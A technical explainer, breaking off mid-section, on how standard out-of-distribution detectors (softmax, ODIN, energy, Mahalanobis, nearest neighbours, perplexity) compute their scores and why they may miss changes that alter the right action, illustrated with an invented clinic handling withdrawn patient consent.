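# Why standard out-of-distribution detectors miss morally relevant novelty

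## What does an out-of-distribution detector look for, and what is morally relevant novelty?

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike those a system learned from. An automatic procedure adjusts a machine-learning model until it gives mostly right answers on a large set of examples, called the training data. People then use the model on new inputs, usually assuming that these will resemble the training data, but often they don't. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that learned to name dishes from photographs of food. Such a program will eventually receive a selfie, and it will name a dish unless something prevents it.

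A model's own confidence is a poor guide when an input is unlike its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random visual noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. An out-of-distribution detector is an extra check that should raise a warning in such cases, so that the system can decline to answer or a person can take over. Researchers have begun to test the same check on AI assistants, where what is new in a situation may be a reason to act differently rather than an unfamiliar object in a photograph.

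### Distribution, score and threshold

A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. The training data are a sample from a much larger population of similar cases, such as all the photographs that restaurant customers take of their plates. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that population and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from anywhere else.

What counts as in-distribution is partly a choice. In their survey, Yang and colleagues define it for most classification tasks by the categories in the training data, so an odd photograph of a known dish still counts. For medical images, they say a model should refuse any input that departs from its training data at all. The choice is harder for large language models, which are trained on so much text that very little is new to them in the strict sense. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment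 Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and counting whatever that set left out as new.

The detector computes a score *s(x)* for each input *x* and flags the input if *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a fixed threshold. Here, a higher score means a more unusual input. Detectors differ mainly in whether they get the score from the model's confidence, the numbers inside the network, or how predictable a text is.

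A detector's output is a single score, whatever it is computed from, so it doesn't show in what way an input was unusual. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tested detectors built around a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object on several kinds of foreign images, including butterflies, handwritten digits and flipped copies of the original photographs. The detectors generally separated the foreign images from the ordinary photographs, but the scores for the different kinds of foreign image overlapped heavily, and attempts to identify the kind from the scores were much less successful.

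An out-of-distribution detector answers a narrow question, which Feng and colleagues phrase as "is this something I've seen before?" They contrast it with "is this safe?", the question for a guard model, which is a classifier trained to label an assistant's conversations safe or unsafe. The two answers can differ for the same input.

### False alarms and AUROC

Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more new inputs but also flag more ordinary ones. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Feng and colleagues chose a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on ordinary, safe conversations.

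Whether a false positive rate of 1% is small depends on how rare the real cases are. Suppose an office handles 10,000 ordinary requests a month and 20 that are new in some way that matters. At that rate, the detector flags 100 ordinary requests. If it also catches half of the 20, staff receive 110 alarms, of which 10 are useful.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random in-distribution one. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel got 95% using only their network's confidence to tell photographs of whole scenes from the kind of single-object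 photographs the network was trained on.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm. If every new input scores higher than exactly 95% of ordinary inputs, the AUROC is 95%. But if the threshold is set so that only the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary inputs trigger the alarm, every new input falls below it and the detector catches none of them. Anyone claiming that a detector "works" therefore needs to report both the AUROC and the share of new inputs caught at a given threshold, or at least state how many false alarms the operator will accept.

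Terms also vary between papers. Some give high scores to normal inputs and others to abnormal ones. This doesn't affect the AUROC as long as each paper is consistent, but it does change what "false positive rate" means. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term for the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as normal, which is close to the opposite of its meaning here.

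### Changed appearance, changed meaning, and distance

New inputs can differ from training inputs in how they look or in what they are. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with driving. When a car's vision system trained on daytime images is used at night, the images are darker but still show the same kinds of things, such as pedestrians and lorries. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same. If the system then encounters a bicycle, and its training included none, that is semantic shift, in which the inputs belong to classes absent from training. For an input *x* with label *y*, covariate shift changes *p(x)* and leaves *p(y|x)* the same, while semantic shift introduces values of *y* that previously had probability zero.

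The line between the two shifts is less firm than the notation suggests. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which calls the whole task "notoriously ill-defined", gives the example of a classifier that has learned only from dogs and vehicles and is then shown a cat. If the classifier learned to separate dogs from vehicles, the cat is a new class, but if it learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is just an unusual animal. The cat alone therefore doesn't determine which shift has occurred. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats both shifts as matters of degree, and the two papers disagree about which shift affects detectors' scores more.

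Inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. A near-distribution input closely resembles the training data and a far-distribution input does not. For a program that reads handwritten digits, a letter of the alphabet is near and a colour photograph of a lorry is far. Researchers draw the line in different places:

- *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image detectors, reserves "near" for datasets that differ from the training data only in meaning; its far sets have an obviously different style as well.
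- *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes near images as perceptually similar to the training data but semantically dissimilar.
- *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), which deals with medical records, calls another group of patients from the same dataset near (the elderly, for a model that learned from the young) and an altogether different dataset far. It also multiplies a single entry in a record by 10, 100 or 1,000, which seems to turn a near case gradually into a far one.
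- *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds a category closer than near, which it calls adjacent. Its example is the same face with a different expression.

All of these measure distance by resemblance. None of them takes account of how much hangs on the difference.

### Morally relevant novelty

A case has morally relevant novelty if it differs from the cases a system was validated on in a way that changes what ought to be done. "Validated" means that the developers checked the system's behaviour on those cases and found it acceptable. Deciding what ought to be done requires a standard from outside the data, such as law, professional duty or ordinary morality, so people with different standards will sometimes disagree about whether a difference is morally relevant.

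A situation can be statistically novel but morally ordinary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the example of finding a pet albino snake that its owner has left unattended. Few people have been in that position, but almost nobody in it would wonder whether to steal the snake. The paper uses the example to argue that sound judgment learned from experience can carry over to new circumstances. A common event can also be morally novel. People withdraw permission every day, but a withdrawal is morally novel for a system whose developers only tested it on permissions that were never withdrawn.

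A single new fact can change what an agent ought to do. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) simulates an autonomous ship under urgent orders to return to base. The ship learns that a sailor has gone overboard and goes back to search while its fuel runs down. In some of the 1,000 simulated runs, a policy that weighs the value of the rescue against the value of getting home turns the ship for home after it has spotted the sailor, though the policy seems reasonable otherwise. On the view the paper adopts, rescue becomes a duty once the sailor is in sight, so the right course can change even if the fuel and the distance to port are the same as a minute earlier. The proposed remedy begins with the ship recognising that it faces a new kind of conflict, which the paper compares to out-of-distribution detection. If the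 comparison holds, the rest of the remedy depends on whether a detector responds to morally relevant details such as the sighting of the sailor.

In a parallel argument within machine learning, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) holds that researchers should judge a safety monitor by whether it discards the model's wrong predictions, since unusual inputs and wrong outputs are different sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise argues that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Morally relevant novelty also shifts the focus from what is unusual to what is at stake. But it differs from error, because a case can be morally novel even if the system responds to it well.

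### The clinic's assistant

The running example here is an invented clinic that uses an AI assistant to handle requests to send patients' records to their relatives. Before release, the developers validated the assistant on many such requests. In every one, the patient's consent was on file and the right action was to send the records. The clinic runs an OOD detector that compares each incoming request with those validation requests. Then two new requests arrive.

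Variant A is the same request in a language that none of the validation requests used. The patient has consented, so the records should be sent. Variant B is the usual request in the usual wording, with one added clause stating that the patient has withdrawn consent, so the records should not be sent.

| | Right action unchanged | Right action changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Input looks familiar** | An ordinary request with consent on file | **Variant B:** the usual request plus a clause saying that the patient has withdrawn consent |
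| **Input looks strange** | **Variant A:** the same request in an unfamiliar language | The withdrawal of consent, in an unfamiliar language |

In the terms above, Variant A is a covariate shift. Variant B is closest to a near-distribution semantic shift, because no validation case called for the answer "do not send". The terms come from the machine-learning literature, but applying them to a question of consent is an inference, and nobody has run a detector on this clinic.

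Variant A, at least, has a real counterpart. One of Feng and colleagues' monitors flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Somebody can check a false alarm like that in a few minutes. If the detector misses Variant B, a patient's records could go to a person the patient no longer wants to have them. The assistant may read the clause and refuse on its own, but the clinic installed the detector for the occasions when the assistant gets it wrong, and a low score offers no protection then.

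Concept shift is a more extreme form of the familiar-but-changed cell. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in *p(y|x)* while *p(x)* stays fixed, so the inputs are the same but the correct answer to them is different. If the clinic decided tomorrow that consent forms lapse after a year, some requests that were fine today would become improper even though their wording stayed the same. A detector that looks only at the request could not respond to this change. Variant B is a fairer test because the evidence is in the text, in a single clause.

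Morally relevant novelty can also occur in inputs that look unusual. *Accounting for Context* (2026) uses a familiar case from legal philosophy, a rule against vehicles in the park, to show that a sound rule may give bad results in a situation its makers did not expect. If the vehicle is an ambulance on its way to somebody who has collapsed, a detector may well flag it, because an ambulance on the grass looks nothing like an ordinary afternoon in the park. Similarly, in the bottom right cell of the table, the foreign language might trigger an alarm that the withdrawal of consent alone would not. A person would then look at the request, as the clinic wants, even if the alarm went off for the wrong reason. The remaining sections are about the cell containing Variant B, which has no foreign language to trigger an alarm, so the input looks familiar even though the right action has changed.

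## How do the standard detectors compute their scores?

Whether a detector could flag Variant B, the usual request plus a withdrawal of consent, depends on what it computes its score from. The standard detectors use a classifier's outputs, its features or, for text, the likelihood of the words under a language model. Features are the internal numbers that a network computes from an input, usually taken from its last layer before the output. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) likewise separates image detectors that use the classifier's response from those that use the geometry of its features. Researchers developed most of these detectors on small photographs, and none of the papers that introduced them dealt with moral cases, so anything the formulas imply about the clinic is an inference.

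Most of the original papers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. They call this share FPR95, but "miss rate" is a clearer name. This threshold allows many false alarms. An office with 10,000 ordinary requests a month would get 500.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

For each class it knows, a classifier computes a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *f₁(x)*, *f₂(x)* and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

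*pᵢ(x)* = exp(*fᵢ(x)*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ(x)*)

The oldest of the standard detectors, maximum softmax probability, uses only the largest of these. With higher scores meaning more unusual inputs, the score is

*s(x)* = 1 − maxᵢ *pᵢ(x)*

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest softmax probability as a score in 2016 because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. They attributed this to the exponentials in the softmax formula. A small increase in one logit can greatly increase that class's share of the probability, so a network rarely spreads its probability evenly, even when the input is nonsense. They found that the largest probability is still useful for comparing inputs. Their digit classifier gave high probabilities to random noise but usually gave higher ones to real digits, with an AUROC of 90%. Across their image tests, the AUROC ranged from 85% to 99%. On text it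 ranged from 61% to 95%, and the lowest figure was for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspapers and tested on blog posts in a similar style.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that is still hard to beat. The score measures how clearly the classifier favors one known class over the others, so a very strange input can score as familiar if it resembles one class much more than the rest.

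Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one input the logits (6, 1, 1) and another the logits (2, −3, −3), which are each 4 lower. The exponentials of the first set are about 403.4, 2.7 and 2.7, so the largest softmax probability is 403.4 / 408.9, or 0.987. Subtracting 4 from every logit divides every exponential by e⁴, or about 54.6. This factor cancels when softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all three, so the second input's largest probability is also 0.987. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits.

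ODIN, the method that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced, modifies the softmax score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a constant *T*, called the temperature:

*pᵢ(x; T)* = exp(*fᵢ(x)*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ(x)*/*T*)

At the usual temperature of 1, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) get almost the same score, because both give a largest probability above 0.9999. At a temperature of 10, their largest probabilities are 0.58 and 0.79. The logits (6, 1, 1) and (2, −3, −3) get the same score at every temperature, because they differ only by a constant, which cancels.

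ODIN also changes the image slightly before scoring it. It moves each pixel by a tiny amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the largest probability:

*x̃* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ *pᵢ(x; T)*)

The idea is that this nudge tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for foreign ones, which moves their scores further apart. In the paper's headline result, the miss rate fell from 34.7% with plain softmax to 4.3% with ODIN. The network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the foreign images came from another photograph collection. With a different network, the miss rate on the same images fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN's developers chose *T* and *ε* using 1,000 images from each foreign collection they tested, which a deployed system might not have. They report that it seemed not to matter which foreign images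 they used for this step.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the largest probability with a quantity called energy:

*E(x)* = −*T* · log Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ(x)*/*T*)

The score is the energy, *s(x)* = *E(x)*, usually with *T* = 1. The sum in *E(x)* is the denominator of the softmax formula, so computing energy from a softmax classifier requires no retraining. Because the largest logit dominates the sum, energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. Energy is therefore low when the network produces a large logit for at least one class.

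The two inputs that tied under softmax have different energies. The energy of (6, 1, 1) is −log 408.9, or about −6.01, and the energy of (2, −3, −3) is about −2.01. The second is higher, so the energy detector treats (2, −3, −3) as the more unusual input. Adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies the sum of exponentials by e^*c*, which lowers the energy by exactly *c*. In softmax, the same factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

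Liu and colleagues express the relation between the two scores in one line:

log maxᵢ *pᵢ(x)* = *E(x)* + maxᵢ *fᵢ(x)*

For (6, 1, 1) this is −6.01 + 6, and for (2, −3, −3) it is −2.01 + 2. Both come to about −0.01, the logarithm of 0.987. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two terms cancels part of the difference that a detector needs. In an example from their paper, a CIFAR-10 network gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar kind of photograph and 0.99 to an unfamiliar image of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

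The energy score reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average miss rate over six collections of foreign images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections, so the gain was mostly at the threshold that the paper reported. Liu and colleagues also retrained the network to give high energy to a large set of outlier images. This reduced the average miss rate to 3.3%, but it requires examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance.

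Energy was meant to track how common an input is in the training distribution, with high energy for rare inputs. But standard training rewards the network for a high softmax probability on the correct class, and that probability doesn't change if every logit for an input rises or falls by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which is what energy adds to softmax. Energy works when a network produces larger logits for familiar inputs, and only experiments can show whether a given network does.

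### Scores from features

A network outputs one number per class, while its features may contain hundreds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that training fits the outputs too closely to the labels, so an abnormal input can get high confidence simply by lying far from the boundary between two classes. They looked for abnormal inputs in the features instead, using a distance that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described in 1936.

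Their detector first runs the training data through the network and records the features *z* of each example. It then computes the mean *μᵢ* of the features in each class *i*, and a single covariance matrix *C* for all classes, which describes how far examples usually spread around their class mean in each direction. For a new input, it computes the distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

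*Dᵢ(x)* = (*z* − *μᵢ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μᵢ*)

*s(x)* = minᵢ *Dᵢ(x)*

*Dᵢ* is a squared distance. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives more weight to departures in directions where the training examples vary little.

Suppose a network has only two features and class A has its mean at (0, 0). Its examples have a standard deviation of 2 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical axis, and the two features vary independently. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, so Euclidean distance doesn't distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread along each axis, so (2, 0) gets a score of 2²/4 = 1 and (0, 2) gets a score of 2²/0.25 = 16. The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, where many training examples lie, and (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, where almost none do.

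Lee and colleagues justified the method with a fact about Gaussian distributions (bell curves, in any number of dimensions). If the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, then the probability of each class given the features has the form of a softmax. They suggested that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. This doesn't strictly follow, since features with other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities. But they supported the suggestion by showing that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own outputs.

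Lee and colleagues highlighted a comparison with ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. When the foreign images were photographs of scenes, ODIN caught 45.6% of them and the new detector caught 90.9%. Much of the improvement came from additions to the distance formula. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with house numbers, the distance alone caught 54.5% of the foreign images, compared with 32.5% for softmax and 86.6% for ODIN. It reached 96.4% only after Lee and colleagues added a pixel nudge similar to ODIN's and combined the distances from several layers. They also criticised ODIN for needing foreign images to choose its settings, and reported that their own method performed well with settings chosen from training data alone.

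Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, corrected for the fact that the distance adds up departures in every direction, including directions that have little to do with the differences between classes. Their relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian to all the training data together, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance to it:

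*s(x)* = minᵢ [*Dᵢ(x)* − *D₀(x)*]

Here *D₀* uses the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The score compares how well the input fits one class with how well it fits the training data in general. Ren and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, a standard way of comparing two explanations of the same observation.

The subtraction can reverse the order of two inputs. Add to the example a class B of the same size and spread as A, with its mean at (6, 0). The training data as a whole then have their mean at (3, 0), a variance of 4 + 9 = 13 along the horizontal axis and an unchanged variance of 0.25 along the vertical axis. Class A remains the closer class for both points:

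| Point | Distance to class A | Distance to all training data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre of A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |

Relative distance gives (0, 2) the same score as the centre of class A. The two classes don't differ along the vertical axis, so moving in that direction raises both distances equally, and the increase cancels in the subtraction. The point (2, 0) has moved from A towards B, so it keeps most of its score. Relative distance is therefore useful when new inputs differ from old ones in the same ways that the old classes differ from each other, but it is a poor choice for finding differences that none of the training classes reflect.

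On four near-distribution tasks, the relative distance generally outperformed the original when the network had not been trained further on the classes in question. The largest gain was in sorting requests by what the user wants, where the AUROC rose from 75% to 92% with a language model pretrained on other text. Among networks trained from scratch, the largest gain was on DNA sequences, from 53% to 69%. When Ren and colleagues further trained large pretrained networks on the classes in question, most of the advantage disappeared, although it remained on the DNA sequences.

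Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They applied a statistical test of normality to the features of each class and found that the features were not normally distributed. Their detector stores the features of the training examples instead of summarising them by means and a covariance. It rescales each set of features to length 1, measures the Euclidean distance from the new input to every stored example, and sorts the distances. The score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest example:

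*u* = *z* / ‖*z*‖

*s(x)* = ‖*u* − *u₍ₖ₎*‖

where *u₍ₖ₎* is the *k*-th closest stored example. The score measures how isolated the input is. If its distances to the closest training examples are 0.05, 0.31 and 0.33, the score is 0.05 for *k* = 1 and 0.33 for *k* = 3. A larger *k* prevents a single odd training example from making a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100, after trying values from 1 to 5,000.

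After rescaling, only the direction of the features matters. The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the detector gives them the same score. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found rescaling essential to good performance. Supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place examples of the same class close together in its features, also helped. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average miss rate was 11.1% with this method and 29.2% with ordinary training.

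### Scores from the likelihood of a text

Language models offer a more direct measure of how common an input is. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each token on the basis of those before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all *n* tokens into one score:

*s(x)* = exp(−(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*))

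If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice between four equally likely tokens.

Averaging over tokens prevents the score from simply measuring length. A text of 10 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each has an overall probability of about one in a thousand, and a text of 20 such tokens about one in a million, but both have a perplexity of 2. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports that the overall probability was highly sensitive to length, so it uses perplexity instead. Its formula is the inverse of the one above, so a low value in that paper indicates an unusual text. A drawback of averaging is that a few unexpected words in a long text change the score only slightly.

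Perplexity doesn't need classes or labels, because it is computed from a language model's estimate of *p(x)*, the probability of the input itself. Softmax instead estimates *p(y|x)*, the probability of a label given the input. The text detector's developers trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on the in-distribution texts and then scored new texts with it. They also found that repetition could lower a text's perplexity considerably, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict, so a text with low perplexity may still be unfamiliar.

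If a model generates text, a detector can also compute the perplexity of that text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) does this for translation and summarisation models, and notes that this score is analogous to maximum softmax probability because it measures the model's confidence in its own output. For both kinds of model, the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs overlapped so much that the paper calls perplexity ill-suited to OOD detection.

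The formulas limit which detectors the clinic could use. In every validated request, the right action was to send the records, so if the classes are the possible actions, the validation data contain only one class. With one class, the largest softmax probability is always 1, and the relative Mahalanobis distance is always 0 because the class is the whole training set. The clinic could create more classes by sorting its requests by type of record, but those classes would have nothing to do with consent. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and perplexity don't have this problem because they can be computed from a single group of examples.

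### The detectors side by side

Sun and colleagues tested five of the detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network, using five sets of images from outside CIFAR-10. The table gives each detector's average miss rate. The experiment did not include relative Mahalanobis distance or perplexity.

| Detector | Computed from | A high score means that | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | No class clearly wins | 57.7% |
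| ODIN | Outputs, after a nudge to the input | No class clearly wins, even after the nudge | 38.4% |
| Energy | Outputs | All the logits are low | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | The input is far from every class mean | 37.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Features | The input fits no class much better than it fits the data as a whole | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | Few training examples are close by | 29.2% |
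| Perplexity | Likelihood of the text | The words are hard to predict | Not tested |

The averages hide large differences between collections. Mahalanobis distance missed 6% of the images in one collection of scene photographs and 84% in another. Its average AUROC, 86.5%, was the lowest of the five detectors, although its average miss rate was slightly better than those of ODIN and energy. Nearest neighbours had the best average on both measures, but Sun and colleagues developed that method themselves. Each of the earlier papers also reported that its own method beat the previous ones, so the headline results are a better guide to how the field developed than to which detector is best.

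Researchers still use all seven scores for comparison. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) includes maximum softmax probability, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance in a benchmark for systems that keep learning new classes. It classes Mahalanobis distance as a calibration-time method, because the means and covariance must first be computed from the training data, and the other three as inference-time methods. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares its method with nearest neighbours and both Mahalanobis distances. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes maximum softmax probability as still a reference point and includes energy and Mahalanobis distance among its ten baselines. For AI assistants, Feng and colleagues tested perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, as well as detectors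 based on disagreement between several models and detectors based on instructions to a language model.

Widely used detectors can be unreliable in a new setting. Wisell and Sekeh tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on everyday photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. When everyday photographs were the familiar images and pictures of plants and animals were the foreign ones, the AUROC was 98.5% for energy, 93.1% for Mahalanobis distance and 87.9% for maximum softmax probability. When some types of tissue were familiar and others were new, the AUROC fell to 43.6% for energy and 29.9% for maximum softmax probability. Random scoring would give 50%, so these two detectors tended to rate the familiar tissue as more unusual than the new. Mahalanobis distance still reached 79.6%, but its AUROC was only 53.5% on tissue images from an unrelated source.

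## Do the scores respond to changed appearance or to changed meaning?

Most of the miss rates in the previous section come from foreign images that differed from the training images in several ways at once. A detector trained on photographs of animals and vehicles might flag a house number because the object is new, or because the colours and textures are unusual. Experiments that separate these explanations show that the scores respond to both, but a large change in appearance often outweighs a change in meaning. This matters for Variant B, the clinic's usual request with a withdrawal of consent, because its appearance hardly changes.

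### New objects in the usual style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to show new objects with as little change in appearance as possible. They started from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Those classes come from a much larger collection, ImageNet-21K. Its photographs were collected in the same way, so its remaining classes show other objects in much the same style.

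The researchers couldn't use many of those classes because they overlapped with the known ones. They dropped "frozen dessert" because ice cream is a known class, and violas because people can't reliably tell them from violins in a photograph. They also removed every organism, since the labels for living things are inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and 6 hours checking the images, which left 31,807 images in 637 new classes.

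They tested nine detectors on 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. To test changed appearance, they used three existing datasets that show the known classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-C has corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R has renditions such as paintings, tattoos and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings. The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing new classes from each kind of known-class image.

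| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

An AUROC below 50% means the detector tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round. In 61.1% of comparisons, the energy score rates an image such as a painting of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of an object the network never learned.

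Networks often misclassify paintings and tattoos, so an alarm on one can be useful even when its class is known. But many of the alarms were on images that the network had classified correctly, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted separately. At a threshold that caught 75% of the new classes, softmax rejected 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs and 41.9% of the correctly classified renditions. Energy rejected 19.3% and 61.2%, and Mahalanobis distance 59.0% and 80.2%.

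Another possible explanation is that the renditions were further from the training data. To check this, the researchers used a separate network to measure how closely each image resembled its nearest training photograph, and compared renditions with new objects at similar distances from the training data. Energy still detected the renditions more easily than the new objects. Softmax showed no statistically significant difference, so the bias towards appearance is stronger in some detectors than in others.

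In one example, the network correctly classified a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and the energy score rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Zooming in on the ostrich changed neither the correct label nor the network's answer, and the network's confidence was still 98%. But the energy score now rated the photograph as more familiar than only 83.7% of those images, and for two newer detectors the figure fell to about 61%.

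The researchers also ran detectors on five networks with random, untrained weights. These networks have learned nothing from data, so a sensible detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on any comparison. The AUROC was near 50% for the new classes, but the detectors tended to rate blurred photographs as more unusual than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as less unusual. Some of the response to appearance must therefore come from the design of the network and the detector. This can't explain the results for renditions in the table, though, because with trained networks the detectors rate renditions as more unusual.

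Sensitivity to appearance may also have made newer detectors look better than they are. ASH-B, which discards a large part of a network's internal activity before computing a score, beat softmax by 5.5 percentage points when the new classes came from a different photograph collection, but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B tended to flag images that looked like text, which were more common in the other collection.

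### Known objects in a new style

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should accept known classes in a new style, because a good classifier should handle them. Their full-spectrum tests therefore count such images as in-distribution. In one test, a network was trained to classify digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The detector had to flag images of letters but accept digits from MNIST and two other sources, one of them photographs of house numbers.

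When the only familiar images were MNIST digits, the energy score separated them from the letters with an AUROC of 99.7%. When digits from the other sources also counted as familiar, its AUROC fell to 25.5%. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 88.8% to 32.5%, while that of Mahalanobis distance fell only from 88.4% to 79.1%.

These falls partly reflect the mix of images, since the other sources supplied 35,330 of the 45,330 familiar digits. A network that has only seen handwriting may well misread house numbers. A test on chest X-rays is closer to practical use. The training images came from one collection, some of the familiar images came from other sources, and the near-distribution inputs were bone X-rays and CT scans. The average AUROC was 21.7% for softmax and 45.5% for energy, though only 375 of the familiar images came from the other sources.

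One score in the digit experiment measures only style. It uses the mean and spread of the values in the network's first layer, which reflect contrast and texture much more than shape. On the older version of the test, which has no restyled digits, this score beat softmax, ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis distance, with an average AUROC of 99.8% on near-distribution images and more than 99.9% on far ones. A detector could therefore get an almost perfect result on a widely used test with hardly any information about what the images showed.

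Yang, Zhou and Liu used the same style score to build a detector that concentrates on meaning. They assumed that the features of an image consist of a semantic part *xₛ* and a style part *xₙ* that vary independently, so that *p(x)* = *p(xₛ)* · *p(xₙ)*. Dividing by the style part then leaves the semantic part:

log *p(xₛ)* = log *p(x)* − log *p(xₙ)*

The detector flags images for which this quantity is low. In the full-spectrum test, it separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 96.7%. But on the older test it averaged 93.9% on near-distribution images, compared with 99.5% for energy. Removing style from a score also removes information that often helps detection.

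### Evidence that meaning matters more

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* reached a partly different conclusion by sorting images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of changed meaning and eight of changed appearance. To assign the levels, the researchers split the features of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, into two halves. They trained the split on pairs of captions that differed in either the object or the style, then applied it to images.

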